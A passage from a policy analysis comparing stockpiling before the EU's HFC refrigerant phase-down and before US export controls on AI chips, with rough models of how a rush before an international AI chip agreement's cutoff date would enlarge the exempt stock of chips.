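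The tripling is less damaging than it looks because just over half of the 468 companies imported equipment, which the old rules had not covered. The bulk figures don't include the gas inside that equipment. The number of bulk importers still rose substantially, from 114 to 195.

If the new reporters had been importing the extra gas for years, total imports should have stayed high in 2015. Instead, HFC imports fell by more than 50,000 tonnes that year, even though the number of bulk importers rose again, to 317. That left imports only about 5,700 tonnes above their 2013 level, a tenth of the 2014 jump. Better reporting therefore probably explains about a tenth of the jump, and stockpiling most of the rest.

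This test is not conclusive. An importer who had never reported before 2014 would have received little quota and might have had to cut back in 2015, in which case the fall would hide some of the earlier unreported trade. But the European Commission, which had been monitoring the market through consultants since 2015, also concluded in 2020 that many companies had stored very large quantities in 2014.

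### What the stock did to prices and to the phase-down

The European Commission's *On the availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020) reports that prices of the most common HFCs hardly moved in 2015 and 2016. By 2017 stocks were running down, and from the middle of that year prices rose quickly, reaching 6 to 13 times their original level in early 2018. Some buyers in Germany, Italy and Spain reported shortages. The Commission thinks the low prices of the first two years may have delayed the switch to less harmful gases, because buyers saw no urgency.

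The stock may not be the only reason for those low prices. The 2015 ceiling of 183 million tonnes CO2e was higher than the amount companies had placed on the market in 2013, so it would not have caused much scarcity by itself. Companies used only 168 million tonnes of it.

A rough calculation shows how long such a stock can last. Companies placed about 103 million tonnes CO2e more on the market in 2014 than in 2013. Call this stock A, and suppose that users need an amount D each year while the law allows new supplies of C. The stock only has to cover the gap between them, so it lasts for

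A / (D − C) years.

Under a complete ban, annual demand of 170 million tonnes would exhaust the stock in a little over seven months. A ceiling 30% below demand would leave a gap of 51 million tonnes a year, and the stock would last two years. With a ceiling 10% below demand, it would last six. These estimates are simplified, because rising prices reduce demand and some owners hold on to their gas, hoping to sell it later. They still suggest why a stock equal to seven months of normal use could delay scarcity until 2017, and why stockpiles last longer under gradual limits than sudden ones.

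Gradual limits also give buyers a reason to stockpile before each cut. A steep cut was due in 2018, and companies stockpiled again in 2017. According to Polish data, firms there had stored four times what the country normally used in a year. Gas cylinders became scarce across the EU because firms were storing full ones instead of returning empty ones. Prices then fell during 2018, partly because this stock came onto the market, but at the end of 2019 buyers further down the supply chain were still paying 4 to 6 times as much as in 2015. Gas distributors also told the Commission that demand for replacement gases had weakened because an older, more harmful refrigerant was widely available again, apparently from stocks.

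Equipment importers stockpiled authorisations as well as gas. From 2017 they needed these authorisations from quota holders to cover the HFCs inside the machines they imported. By 2018 they had built up a reserve two and a half times what they used that year. If a chip agreement let parties save or trade unused allowances, they would presumably stockpile them too.

None of this stopped the phase-down. Between 2015 and 2018, the amount of HFCs supplied to the EU market, including gas in equipment, fell by 37% in CO2e terms. The EU has since extended its schedule to a complete phase-out by 2050, according to the European Environment Agency's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase-down in Europe*. Smuggling followed the price rise, as it had in America. The Commission found clear evidence of illegal imports but could not reliably quantify them. Smuggling has continued, and in October 2026 Italian police seized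 42.8 tonnes of illegal HFCs near Taranto, Cooling Post reported.

American importers later had a similar opportunity to stockpile, because Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs in 2020 and the first allowances applied in 2022. A comparable figure for American stockpiling is harder to find. EPA's *Analysis of 2022-2025 HFC Allocation Program Data* (2026) starts when the allowances did, but a rush would show up in imports during 2021 or in the stocks that companies held at the start of 2022. The American case therefore can't yet confirm the pattern seen in Europe.

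### From stored gas to installed chips

Conditions in Europe in 2014 were close to ideal for a rush. In the rule for buying early, q and e were both about 1, because the limit and the exemption were certain. The scarcity value S eventually reached 500 to 1,200, since gas that cost 100 in 2014 would have sold for 600 to 1,300 in early 2018, although an owner who sold in 2015 or 2016 would have gained almost nothing. The cost k of buying early was small, because a sealed cylinder keeps for years and needs only a warehouse. Foreign factories could also supply nearly twice the usual amount within a year.

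Chips lose value in storage, so buying them early costs more than buying HFCs early. If scarcity adds the same value to both, a chip exemption should cause a smaller rush than the HFC quotas did. Europe's 90% increase shows that buyers can respond strongly when nothing limits their purchases, but it is not a forecast for chips.

After the cutoff date, exempted chips would be a harder problem for the drafters than stockpiled refrigerant. Owners have to replace refrigerant that leaks, so the stock shrinks with use, but running a chip barely wears it out. Chips lose value within a few years mainly because newer ones outperform them, and a limit on new chips would slow or stop that. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms could even make an old chip more useful each year. Installed chips are more like the CFCs already inside old machines and insulating foam than the gas in cylinders.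 Rich countries ended CFC production by 1996, yet emissions from the CFCs left in equipment and foam between 2000 and 2020 equalled 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to a study described in Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use*.

An early purchase of chips still delays a limit by an amount that drafters can estimate, provided that owners may not replace exempt chips when they fail. Suppose that a rush makes the exempt stock larger by a fraction x, and that a fraction d of the stock goes out of service each year. The delay t is then the solution of

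(1 + x)(1 − d)^t = 1.

If the rush adds 25% to the stock and a fifth of the chips drop out each year, the delay t is one year, so the stock falls to each level a year later than it would have without the rush. If only a tenth drop out each year, the delay is about 2.1 years. These rates are illustrative, and owners of exempt equipment tend to keep it running for longer than usual. If each party may instead replace old chips up to a ceiling based on its past holdings, the dropout rate d is in effect zero and the extra capacity never goes away. In that case, the lesson from refrigerants that a stockpile postpones a ban without cancelling it no longer applies.

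A cap on yearly chip purchases during the negotiations could limit the rush. Like the American CFC allowances before 1996, it would force anyone building a stockpile to draw on a fixed supply. The cap would have to start early, because buyers could otherwise rush to beat it. It would also need to include the countries that produce the chips. CFC smuggling lasted because factories abroad were still producing legally. AI chips have far fewer makers, so an agreement that included the main producing countries could cut off most of the supply at its source.

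Even a short delay could matter more for chips than it did for refrigerants. The amount of gas limits the harm from an extra tonne of HFC, and a year's delay adds roughly a year's worth of extra warming, but the harm from extra chips depends on what their owners do with them in the meantime. In a year, 10,000 H100s could complete hundreds of training runs as large as the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

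## What buyers did before chip export controls

Export controls are the closest precedent for a limit on AI chips, because they restrict the same goods as an agreement would. The United States has repeatedly tightened its controls on sales to China since 2020. These controls normally apply to the sale or shipment, so a Chinese company could keep using any chip that arrived before the cutoff date. In the rule for buying early, e was therefore close to 1 until November 2026, when a new American rule partly changed this. Orders rose before most of the controls. It is much harder to tell how many extra chips reached China, because many of the figures come from unnamed sources and count orders, which a sudden control can stop before delivery.

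### How a control takes effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules and decides how much warning companies get before they must comply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, would have capped most countries outside a group of close partners at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), BIS published the rule on January 13 but required compliance only from May 15. The rule also had a savings clause, which lets transactions already under way finish under the old rules. Shipments on their way to a port on May 15 had until June 14 to arrive.

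Four months was enough time for buyers to rush, but it is unclear how much buying the rule brought forward. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so anyone who had hurried to beat it had paid the cost of buying early, k, without benefit.

BIS can also make a rule effective on the day of publication, or delay only part of it. Part of its December 2, 2024 rule applied immediately. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) reports that companies had until December 31 to comply with most of the rest.

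The fastest way for BIS to impose a control is to send a company a letter saying that a named product now needs a licence. The requirement binds that company on receipt, with no published rule or comment period. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about the A100 and H100, then its best data-centre chips. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk. A general rule followed in October. Buyers get no official notice before a letter is sent, though press coverage may give them some warning.

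### Huawei's grace period, 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, designs its own chips but relied on factories abroad to make them, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. On May 15, 2020, BIS announced that factories using American technology would need a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Chips already in production that day could still ship during a 120-day grace period ending September 14, but chips ordered after the announcement did not qualify.

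Taiwanese newspapers reported in May 2020 that Huawei had rushed to place a last order worth about $700 million. TSMC's published accounts are a better guide to what it delivered. They imply sales to Chinese customers of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, $2.7 billion in the third and under $0.8 billion in the fourth. The third-quarter increase, before the deadline, was a little over 20%, but TSMC's total revenue rose 17% in the same quarter, so ordinary growth could explain most of it. The accounts don't separate Huawei from TSMC's other Chinese customers, whose orders may have moved differently.

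Huawei had done most of its stockpiling before the grace period, whose terms left little room for another rush. The stockpiling began in May 2019, when the United States put the company on a trade blacklist. Huawei's annual report shows inventories of 167.4 billion yuan (about $24 billion) at the end of that year, 73% more than a year before, though these included parts of every kind, not just chips. Nikkei reported in May 2020 that Huawei held up to two years' supply of its most important American chips.

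### The A800 and H800, 2023

After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links to other chips so that they fell just outside the limits. By June 2023 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Washington might restrict these too. The Financial Times reported in August that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to arrive that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

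An A800 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them come to roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents. The purchase was substantial, but the companies would have bought many of these chips anyway, because ChatGPT had appeared less than a year before and every large internet company was trying to build something similar. People who described the orders to the Financial Times mentioned both that race and the fear of new controls.

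Nvidia's results give only a rough indication of whether Chinese companies rushed to buy chips before the controls. Its worldwide data-centre revenue more than tripled between the quarter ending in April 2023 and the one ending in October. Its finance chief said that China and the other affected countries consistently provided 20% to 25% of the total over that period. That share should have risen if Chinese companies had been rushing while everyone else bought normally. But Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers in 2023 and had to ration them, so the steady share might reflect only how it divided the supply, even if Chinese orders surged.

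BIS published its new rule on October 17, with most of it due to apply after 30 days. On October 23 it told Nvidia that the requirements for its main data-centre chips applied immediately, which shortened the notice period from 30 days to six. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had already delivered the 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early when the date changed. The change left more than $5 billion of 2024 orders in doubt. It probably had little effect on the stock of chips Chinese companies had bought over the summer, but it stopped them from adding much to it in the weeks before the original date.

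### Machines and memory, 2023 and 2024

Buyers of chipmaking machines had longer to act. The United States restricted exports of advanced machines in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow early in 2023. The Dutch government published its rule on June 30, 2023, effective September 1. It then granted licences to the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, to keep shipping until the end of the year. It partly withdrew the licences shortly before they expired.

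According to the industry association SEMI, companies in China, including foreign-owned ones, spent $28.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. Spending in the rest of the world fell over the same period, from about $79 billion to $68 billion, so a general boom can't explain the rise. According to ASML's accounts, Chinese customers' share of its machine sales by value rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

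If spending in China had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have been about $30 billion lower over the two years. That figure is better treated as an upper limit on the rush than as an estimate of it, because China was also subsidising new factories to become less dependent on imports, a policy that began before the controls, although they strengthened it. ASML attributed its own figures to filling old Chinese orders, mostly for less advanced machines, while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. China's share of ASML's sales was still close to half in the first three quarters of 2024, after the Dutch deadline had passed. Either the backlog explains this or customers were already preparing for the next round of controls, and sales figures alone don't show which.

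Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese firms were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, from Samsung ahead of expected American limits. One of its sources said China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its first controls on such memory, with a compliance date 29 days later. The 30% figure covers only one supplier and has no earlier figure to compare it with, so it doesn't show how much of the buying was extra.

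Memory is more useful to stockpile than finished chips because a manufacturer can put it into whatever processor it designs next. If an agreement exempted installed chips but did not count parts, a party could reach the cutoff date with a modest number of installed chips and enough memory to make many more.

### The H20, 2025

The H20 was Nvidia's next attempt at a chip for China. American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main control covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China*, 2025). The H20 scores about 2,400 and fell outside this control. It counts as only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, but it has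 a large, fast memory, so it runs trained models much better than you would expect from its TPP.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, and Bloomberg reported that American officials were considering limits on the H20. Orders for the chip jumped to $16 billion or more in the first three months of the year, according to the news site The Information, with buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek's success made Chinese firms want chips for running models, and the H20 was the best they could legally get. The possible limits gave them a reason to buy soon. Because both events happened in the same month, the timing of the orders doesn't show how much of the increase was due to each.

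On April 9 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, with no grace period. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending in late April it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. If the reported order figures are roughly right, less than a third of the orders had become sales. Much of the cost of the sudden stop fell on Nvidia, which had been building up inventory to meet the rush.

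The US government agreed to allow H20 sales again that summer, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications for certain chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. If a company had stockpiled H20s because it expected permanent scarcity, the chips' scarcity value, S, may have lasted only a few months.

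### The remote access rule, November 2026

By 2026 Chinese AI companies were renting much of their best hardware. They could not import Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they could pay to use them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on August 31, eleven weeks before the rule appeared, that the US government was considering restrictions on this practice.

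The rush came after a scandal at Nvidia in early November. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, but he had returned by early December. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported on November 12 that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad because they feared Washington would now act. One large cloud provider had discussed the idea internally, some companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering it. The report relied on three unnamed people and gave no quantities. It is good evidence that the companies wanted to move early, but not that they obtained any chips.

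Buyers had very little time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule has two main parts. First, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Second, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are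 more likely to end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

#### Where the threshold lies

A "large amount" of computing means more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each, worth about $23.5 million at the 2025 price. The threshold is 47 times the 16 H100-equivalents at which controls begin in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. On their assumptions, 760 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations for one training run in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still complete two such runs a month.

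Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as one system. Including linked sites is supposed to stop operators from avoiding the limit by splitting up a large cluster. A customer who rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites might still avoid it, but would struggle to train one model across them.

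#### Chips that were already there

Earlier controls did not apply to chips that had already been delivered, but this one applies to some of them. A data centre that imported its chips for other customers now needs a licence if it later starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. A data centre that was already doing so before publication has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain one. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A separate savings clause allows qualifying shipments already en route 30 days to be completed.

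A company that reserved capacity on November 12 therefore secured 90 days of use rather than a lasting exemption. That could still be worthwhile, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about 77 training runs of that size in 90 days. A deadline for using chips may lead companies to do work sooner, just as a deadline for buying chips leads them to buy sooner. The penalty also seems weakest against an operator that already has all the chips it wants, since the stated threat is to withhold future chips.

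Lawyers disagree with the government about whether the older arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions on this point "significant but contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sets out the operators' case. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, so operators who rented chips to Chinese customers could reasonably think they needed no licence. BIS, however, describes the new rule as an extension of existing controls, which already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. The disagreement probably matters most for data centres built abroad with a single Chinese tenant in mind, where it is unclear whether the chips were exported to, say, a Malaysian landlord or for a Chinese user.

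The same problem could arise under a treaty. If an exemption covered only lawfully installed chips, the parties would have to agree on which past deals were lawful, and some owners would not learn whether their deals qualified until after the cutoff date.

#### What has happened since

The rule is less than three weeks old, and most accounts of its effects are second-hand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects several. According to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, Nvidia has asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that even existing orders will not arrive. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are said to be looking for buyers for their chips, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

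This looks like the divestment effect. Once owners could no longer count on an exemption, some tried to sell, and lenders became cautious. It also gives a first indication of L, the loss on a chip that turns out not to be exempt. An operator in Malaysia can still rent its chips to other customers or sell them to a buyer elsewhere, so its L may be fairly small. A Chinese developer with no comparable supplier has more to lose. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

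These companies face pressure from American AI companies as well as from the rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies are trying, at the same time, to stop Chinese rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. If Chinese releases slow over the next year, the rule and this effort will both be possible causes.

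### Long notice, short notice and none

For each episode, the table compares the notice buyers had with the best available figure for their purchases. The first signal is the earliest prominent press report or official act that buyers could have responded to.

| Episode | First signal | Official notice | Purchases | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | May 2019 | 120 days, for chips already in production | TSMC's sales to China up just over 20% in the last quarter | Company accounts |
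| A800 and H800, 2023 | June 2023 | 30 days, cut to 6 | $5 billion ordered, $1 billion of it for 2023 | Unnamed sources |
| Dutch chipmaking machines, 2023 | January 2023 | 63 days, then licences to year end | All equipment: $36.6 billion in 2023, up 29% | Industry association |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Mid-2024 | 29 days | About 30% of Samsung's revenue from it, first half | Unnamed source |
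| H20, 2025 | January 2025 | None | $16 billion ordered, $4.6 billion sold | Unnamed sources; company accounts |
| Remote access, 2026 | August 2026 | 3 days, or 90 for existing providers | No figure | None |

Buyers ordered memory, H20s and A800s months before BIS published anything, based on press reports and their own expectations of US policy, so official notice had little effect on when they started. But a short notice period limited how much sellers could deliver. Most of the reported H20 and A800 orders were still unfilled when the rules took effect, whereas the makers of chipmaking machines had most of 2023 to ship. Huawei's case suggests that a rule's wording can matter as much as the length of notice, because 120 days' notice is of little use to a buyer whose new orders do not qualify.

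These comparisons are rough and could be biased, because officials may choose short notice when they already expect a rush. The largest waves of orders would then tend to come before the most sudden rules, making it look as though short notice causes rushes. The comparisons also don't show whether drafters of an agreement should rely on surprise, since a government can surprise foreign buyers more easily than it can surprise its negotiating partners.

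Separating early purchases from ordinary growth is also harder for chips than it was for refrigerants. The drop in Europe's HFC imports in 2015 was a sign that importers had been stockpiling, but a drop in chip sales after an export ban is not, because the ban would have caused it anyway. A better test would compare monthly deliveries to China with deliveries of similar chips to countries that expected no ban, but chipmakers would have to publish those numbers, and smuggling would distort them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They point out that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan records as exports to China, mostly because the goods pass through other countries. Not all of those servers contain AI chips, but an estimate of the rush based only on official sales would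 miss the ones that do.

### A control on one side only

In all of these episodes, one government restricted what another country's companies could buy. An agreement would restrict the sellers' countries too, which would increase the rush in some ways and reduce it in others.

When only Chinese companies expected a ban, their rush to buy chips partly displaced other customers' orders. Nvidia was rationing its output in 2023, so an A800 for Tencent probably used factory capacity that could have made a chip for someone else. The rush moved chips towards China without adding many to the world's total. Before a treaty, American companies would be rushing to buy as well, and the total could grow only as fast as factories could make chips. A doubling of Chinese orders is therefore weak evidence of how far the world's stock could rise.

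Export controls also leave buyers with other sources. A Chinese company that missed a cutoff could wait for Nvidia's next compliant design, buy Huawei's chips, rent chips abroad or turn to smugglers, and these options held down the scarcity value of its stockpile. An agreement that covered the main producing countries would remove most of them, which would raise that scarcity value and strengthen the temptation to buy early.

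The biggest change under a treaty would be in the governments' own interests. The American record shows that a determined government can cut a rush short in six days, but only when the buyers are on the other side. In April 2025 the United States could stop H20 sales overnight because it wanted China to have fewer chips and needed nobody's consent. In the months before a treaty, each government's own companies would be building too, so it would have strong reason to object to its rival's rush but much less reason to interrupt its own.

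## Estimating how many chips a rush could add

When both sides of an agreement are building, a rush adds only the chips that factories would not otherwise have made. Factories already make AI chips about as fast as they can, so the extra is probably a small fraction of a year's output. Setting the cutoff a year later would exempt far more chips than the rush would add.

### The stock and its growth

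Nobody publishes an official count of AI chips. The best public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), which appears to use Epoch AI's data, gives 21.3 million for the same date, up from 2.5 million in early 2024.

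Computing capacity has since grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that pace holds through December 2026, the stock will then be about 57 million H100-equivalents. The figures behind this extrapolation are uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges for most individual chips run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, so a total of 40 million or 80 million would not be very surprising.

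The most quoted growth figure is a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this describes the new capacity sold each quarter, not the total stock. The stock is currently growing at nearly the same rate, 2.6 times a year, which means it doubles every 8.7 months. Sales grew much faster in 2023, by a factor of about six. Growth in sales may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to tell. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet counted any sales of its newest chips, called Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

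Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents using their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues use 16-bit, but for most chips the result is the same. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which make more difference. Li's index of capacity for running AI agents includes both, and it rose by a factor of 4.6 in the year when plain computing capacity rose by a factor of 2.6. A rush would add the newest chips, so counting them in H100-equivalents could understate how much they matter for running models.

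### Who has the chips

About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence, since the first is based on where the chips are and the second on who owns them, and American companies own many data centres abroad.

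A chip's user may not own it or be in the same country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they depend on. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Projects supported by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of these projects.

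China's total is the least certain because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The top of that range would be about 7% of the world's stock at the time.

### What limits a surge

Chipmakers already have a reason to produce more, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An approaching cutoff would add buyers to a market that is already short of chips.

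Chip fabrication is the slowest limit to relax. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips use, according to notes on a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk. A new plant takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, so the quickest way to make more AI chips is to make fewer phone processors, which come from some of the same production lines. TSMC could switch some of that capacity within months if AI companies outbid phone makers. Finished chips would appear perhaps four to six months later, since a wafer spends about three months in the factory before packaging and testing.

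Extra processors are useless without packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks both, alongside wafers, as the critical parts of the supply chain. Most leading AI chips need a form of packaging called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on one base. Packaging lines are simpler than chip factories, and TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024, so packaging capacity can expand substantially in about a year. High-bandwidth memory production probably takes longer to expand, because two or three companies make nearly all of it and a substantial increase requires new factory space. A buyer who started early could stockpile memory, as Chinese companies did in 2024.

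Power is easier to add quickly than chip-making capacity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A grid connection can take years, but owners can generate power on site. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the United States has enough turbine and engine makers to meet the need, whereas buyers can't get a spare chip factory by paying extra. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) summarises this argument. In Patel's view, power replaced chips as the main constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips will be the constraint again by 2027.

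Finished data-centre space falls somewhere in between. A large new site usually takes one to three years, but Elon Musk's company xAI put its first 100,000 Nvidia chips into a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months. Money might become a limit too. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter the five largest American owners would be spending more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow for any further surge.

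Output from a single supplier can still jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. This is poor evidence of slack across the industry, because Broadcom must have reserved factory time well in advance and other customers may have gone without. The sixfold growth of 2023 is better evidence that the whole industry can surge, but AI chips then used much less of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Google chips add up to about 530,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2023, and TPU shipments alone were almost four times that in one quarter of 2026.

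A rush also can't speed up the part of growth that comes from better designs, because a buyer in a hurry can buy more chips but only of the current model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with the average chip getting 1.35 times better and factories making 1.65 times as many.

None of this gives a precise figure for spare capacity. A reasonable guess is that output could hardly rise with less than four months' notice, might rise by 10% to 25% over a year, and could rise by more over two or three years as new plants opened.

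### Chips delivered but not yet running

Epoch AI counts chips when the maker delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. The count excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory.

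Fast growth makes this backlog large. If the stock doubles every nine months and chips take three months to start running, about 21% of all chips delivered so far are not yet in use. The figure falls to 7% if the lag is one month. Both figures depend on an assumed lag because no public source measures the backlog directly. Nanos and colleagues report that chipmaking countries ship far more GPUs than data centres outside China report installing. They attribute the gap to smuggling, but chips waiting for power would also widen it.

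If only running chips are exempt, the backlog could make the rush larger, because owners could add to the exempt stock by finding power and space for chips they already have. With a three-month lag and a stock of 57 million, they could add 12 million H100-equivalents this way. Power and buildings would limit how fast they could do this, but both can expand faster than chip fabrication.

### Delay against rush

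Let the stock today be 100 and suppose that it doubles every nine months. After T months it is 100 × 2^(T/9), which comes to 252 after a year. Suppose also that an expected cutoff leads factories to make a fraction r more over that period than they otherwise would. The exempt stock is then

100 + 100 × (2^(T/9) − 1) × (1 + r).

A year's delay adds 152. If the rush raises the year's output by a tenth (r = 0.1), it adds another 15, bringing the exempt stock to 267. If the stock instead grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach 260 without the rush and 276 with it.

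A 10% rush adds about as much to the exempt stock as 23 more days of delay. After a year the stock is growing by about 19 a month, so it would go from 252 to 267 in that time without any rush. A government worried about the rush could cancel its effect on the total by moving the cutoff three weeks earlier. The table shows the exempt stock for other delays and larger amounts of spare capacity.

| Delay before the cutoff | No rush | Output up 10% | Output up 50% | Output doubled |
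|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 159 | 165 | 188 | 217 |
| 12 months | 252 | 267 | 328 | 404 |
| 24 months | 635 | 688 | 902 | 1,170 |

The conclusion depends on r being small. If output doubled, the rush would add as many chips as the delay itself, equivalent to about six more months of delay. European imports of HFCs nearly doubled in 2014, but foreign factories had gas to spare, and nothing suggests that chip factories have similar slack. Long delays could add many more chips because they give time for both ordinary growth and new plants. If an agreement took as long to enter into force as START did, about 40 months, the stock would grow to about 22 times its present size at the current pace, though factories probably could not keep up that pace for so long.

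If the stock starts at 57 million H100-equivalents, even a 10% rush over a year adds nearly 9 million. That is a dozen times the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at about 700,000. If the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues say, the rush matters even though the delay is worse.

The rush would probably have more effect on who holds the exempt chips than on how many there are. Suppose factories can't make more than planned, so the stock reaches 252 whatever buyers do. China starts with 10 of the first 100 chips and would normally get a tenth of the next 152, ending with about 25. If its buyers pay enough to get 15% of the new chips instead, China ends with 33, and everyone else has eight fewer. China's share of the exempt stock rises from 10% to 13%, and it keeps that share until chips start to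 fail.

IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a similar trade-off in today's market. Nvidia reportedly moved production from the H200, an older chip it had been making for China, to its new Vera Rubin line because of strong American demand. The same factory capacity produces more computing power when it is used to make newer chips, so IFP argues that the United States loses more computing power from each exported H200 than China gains.

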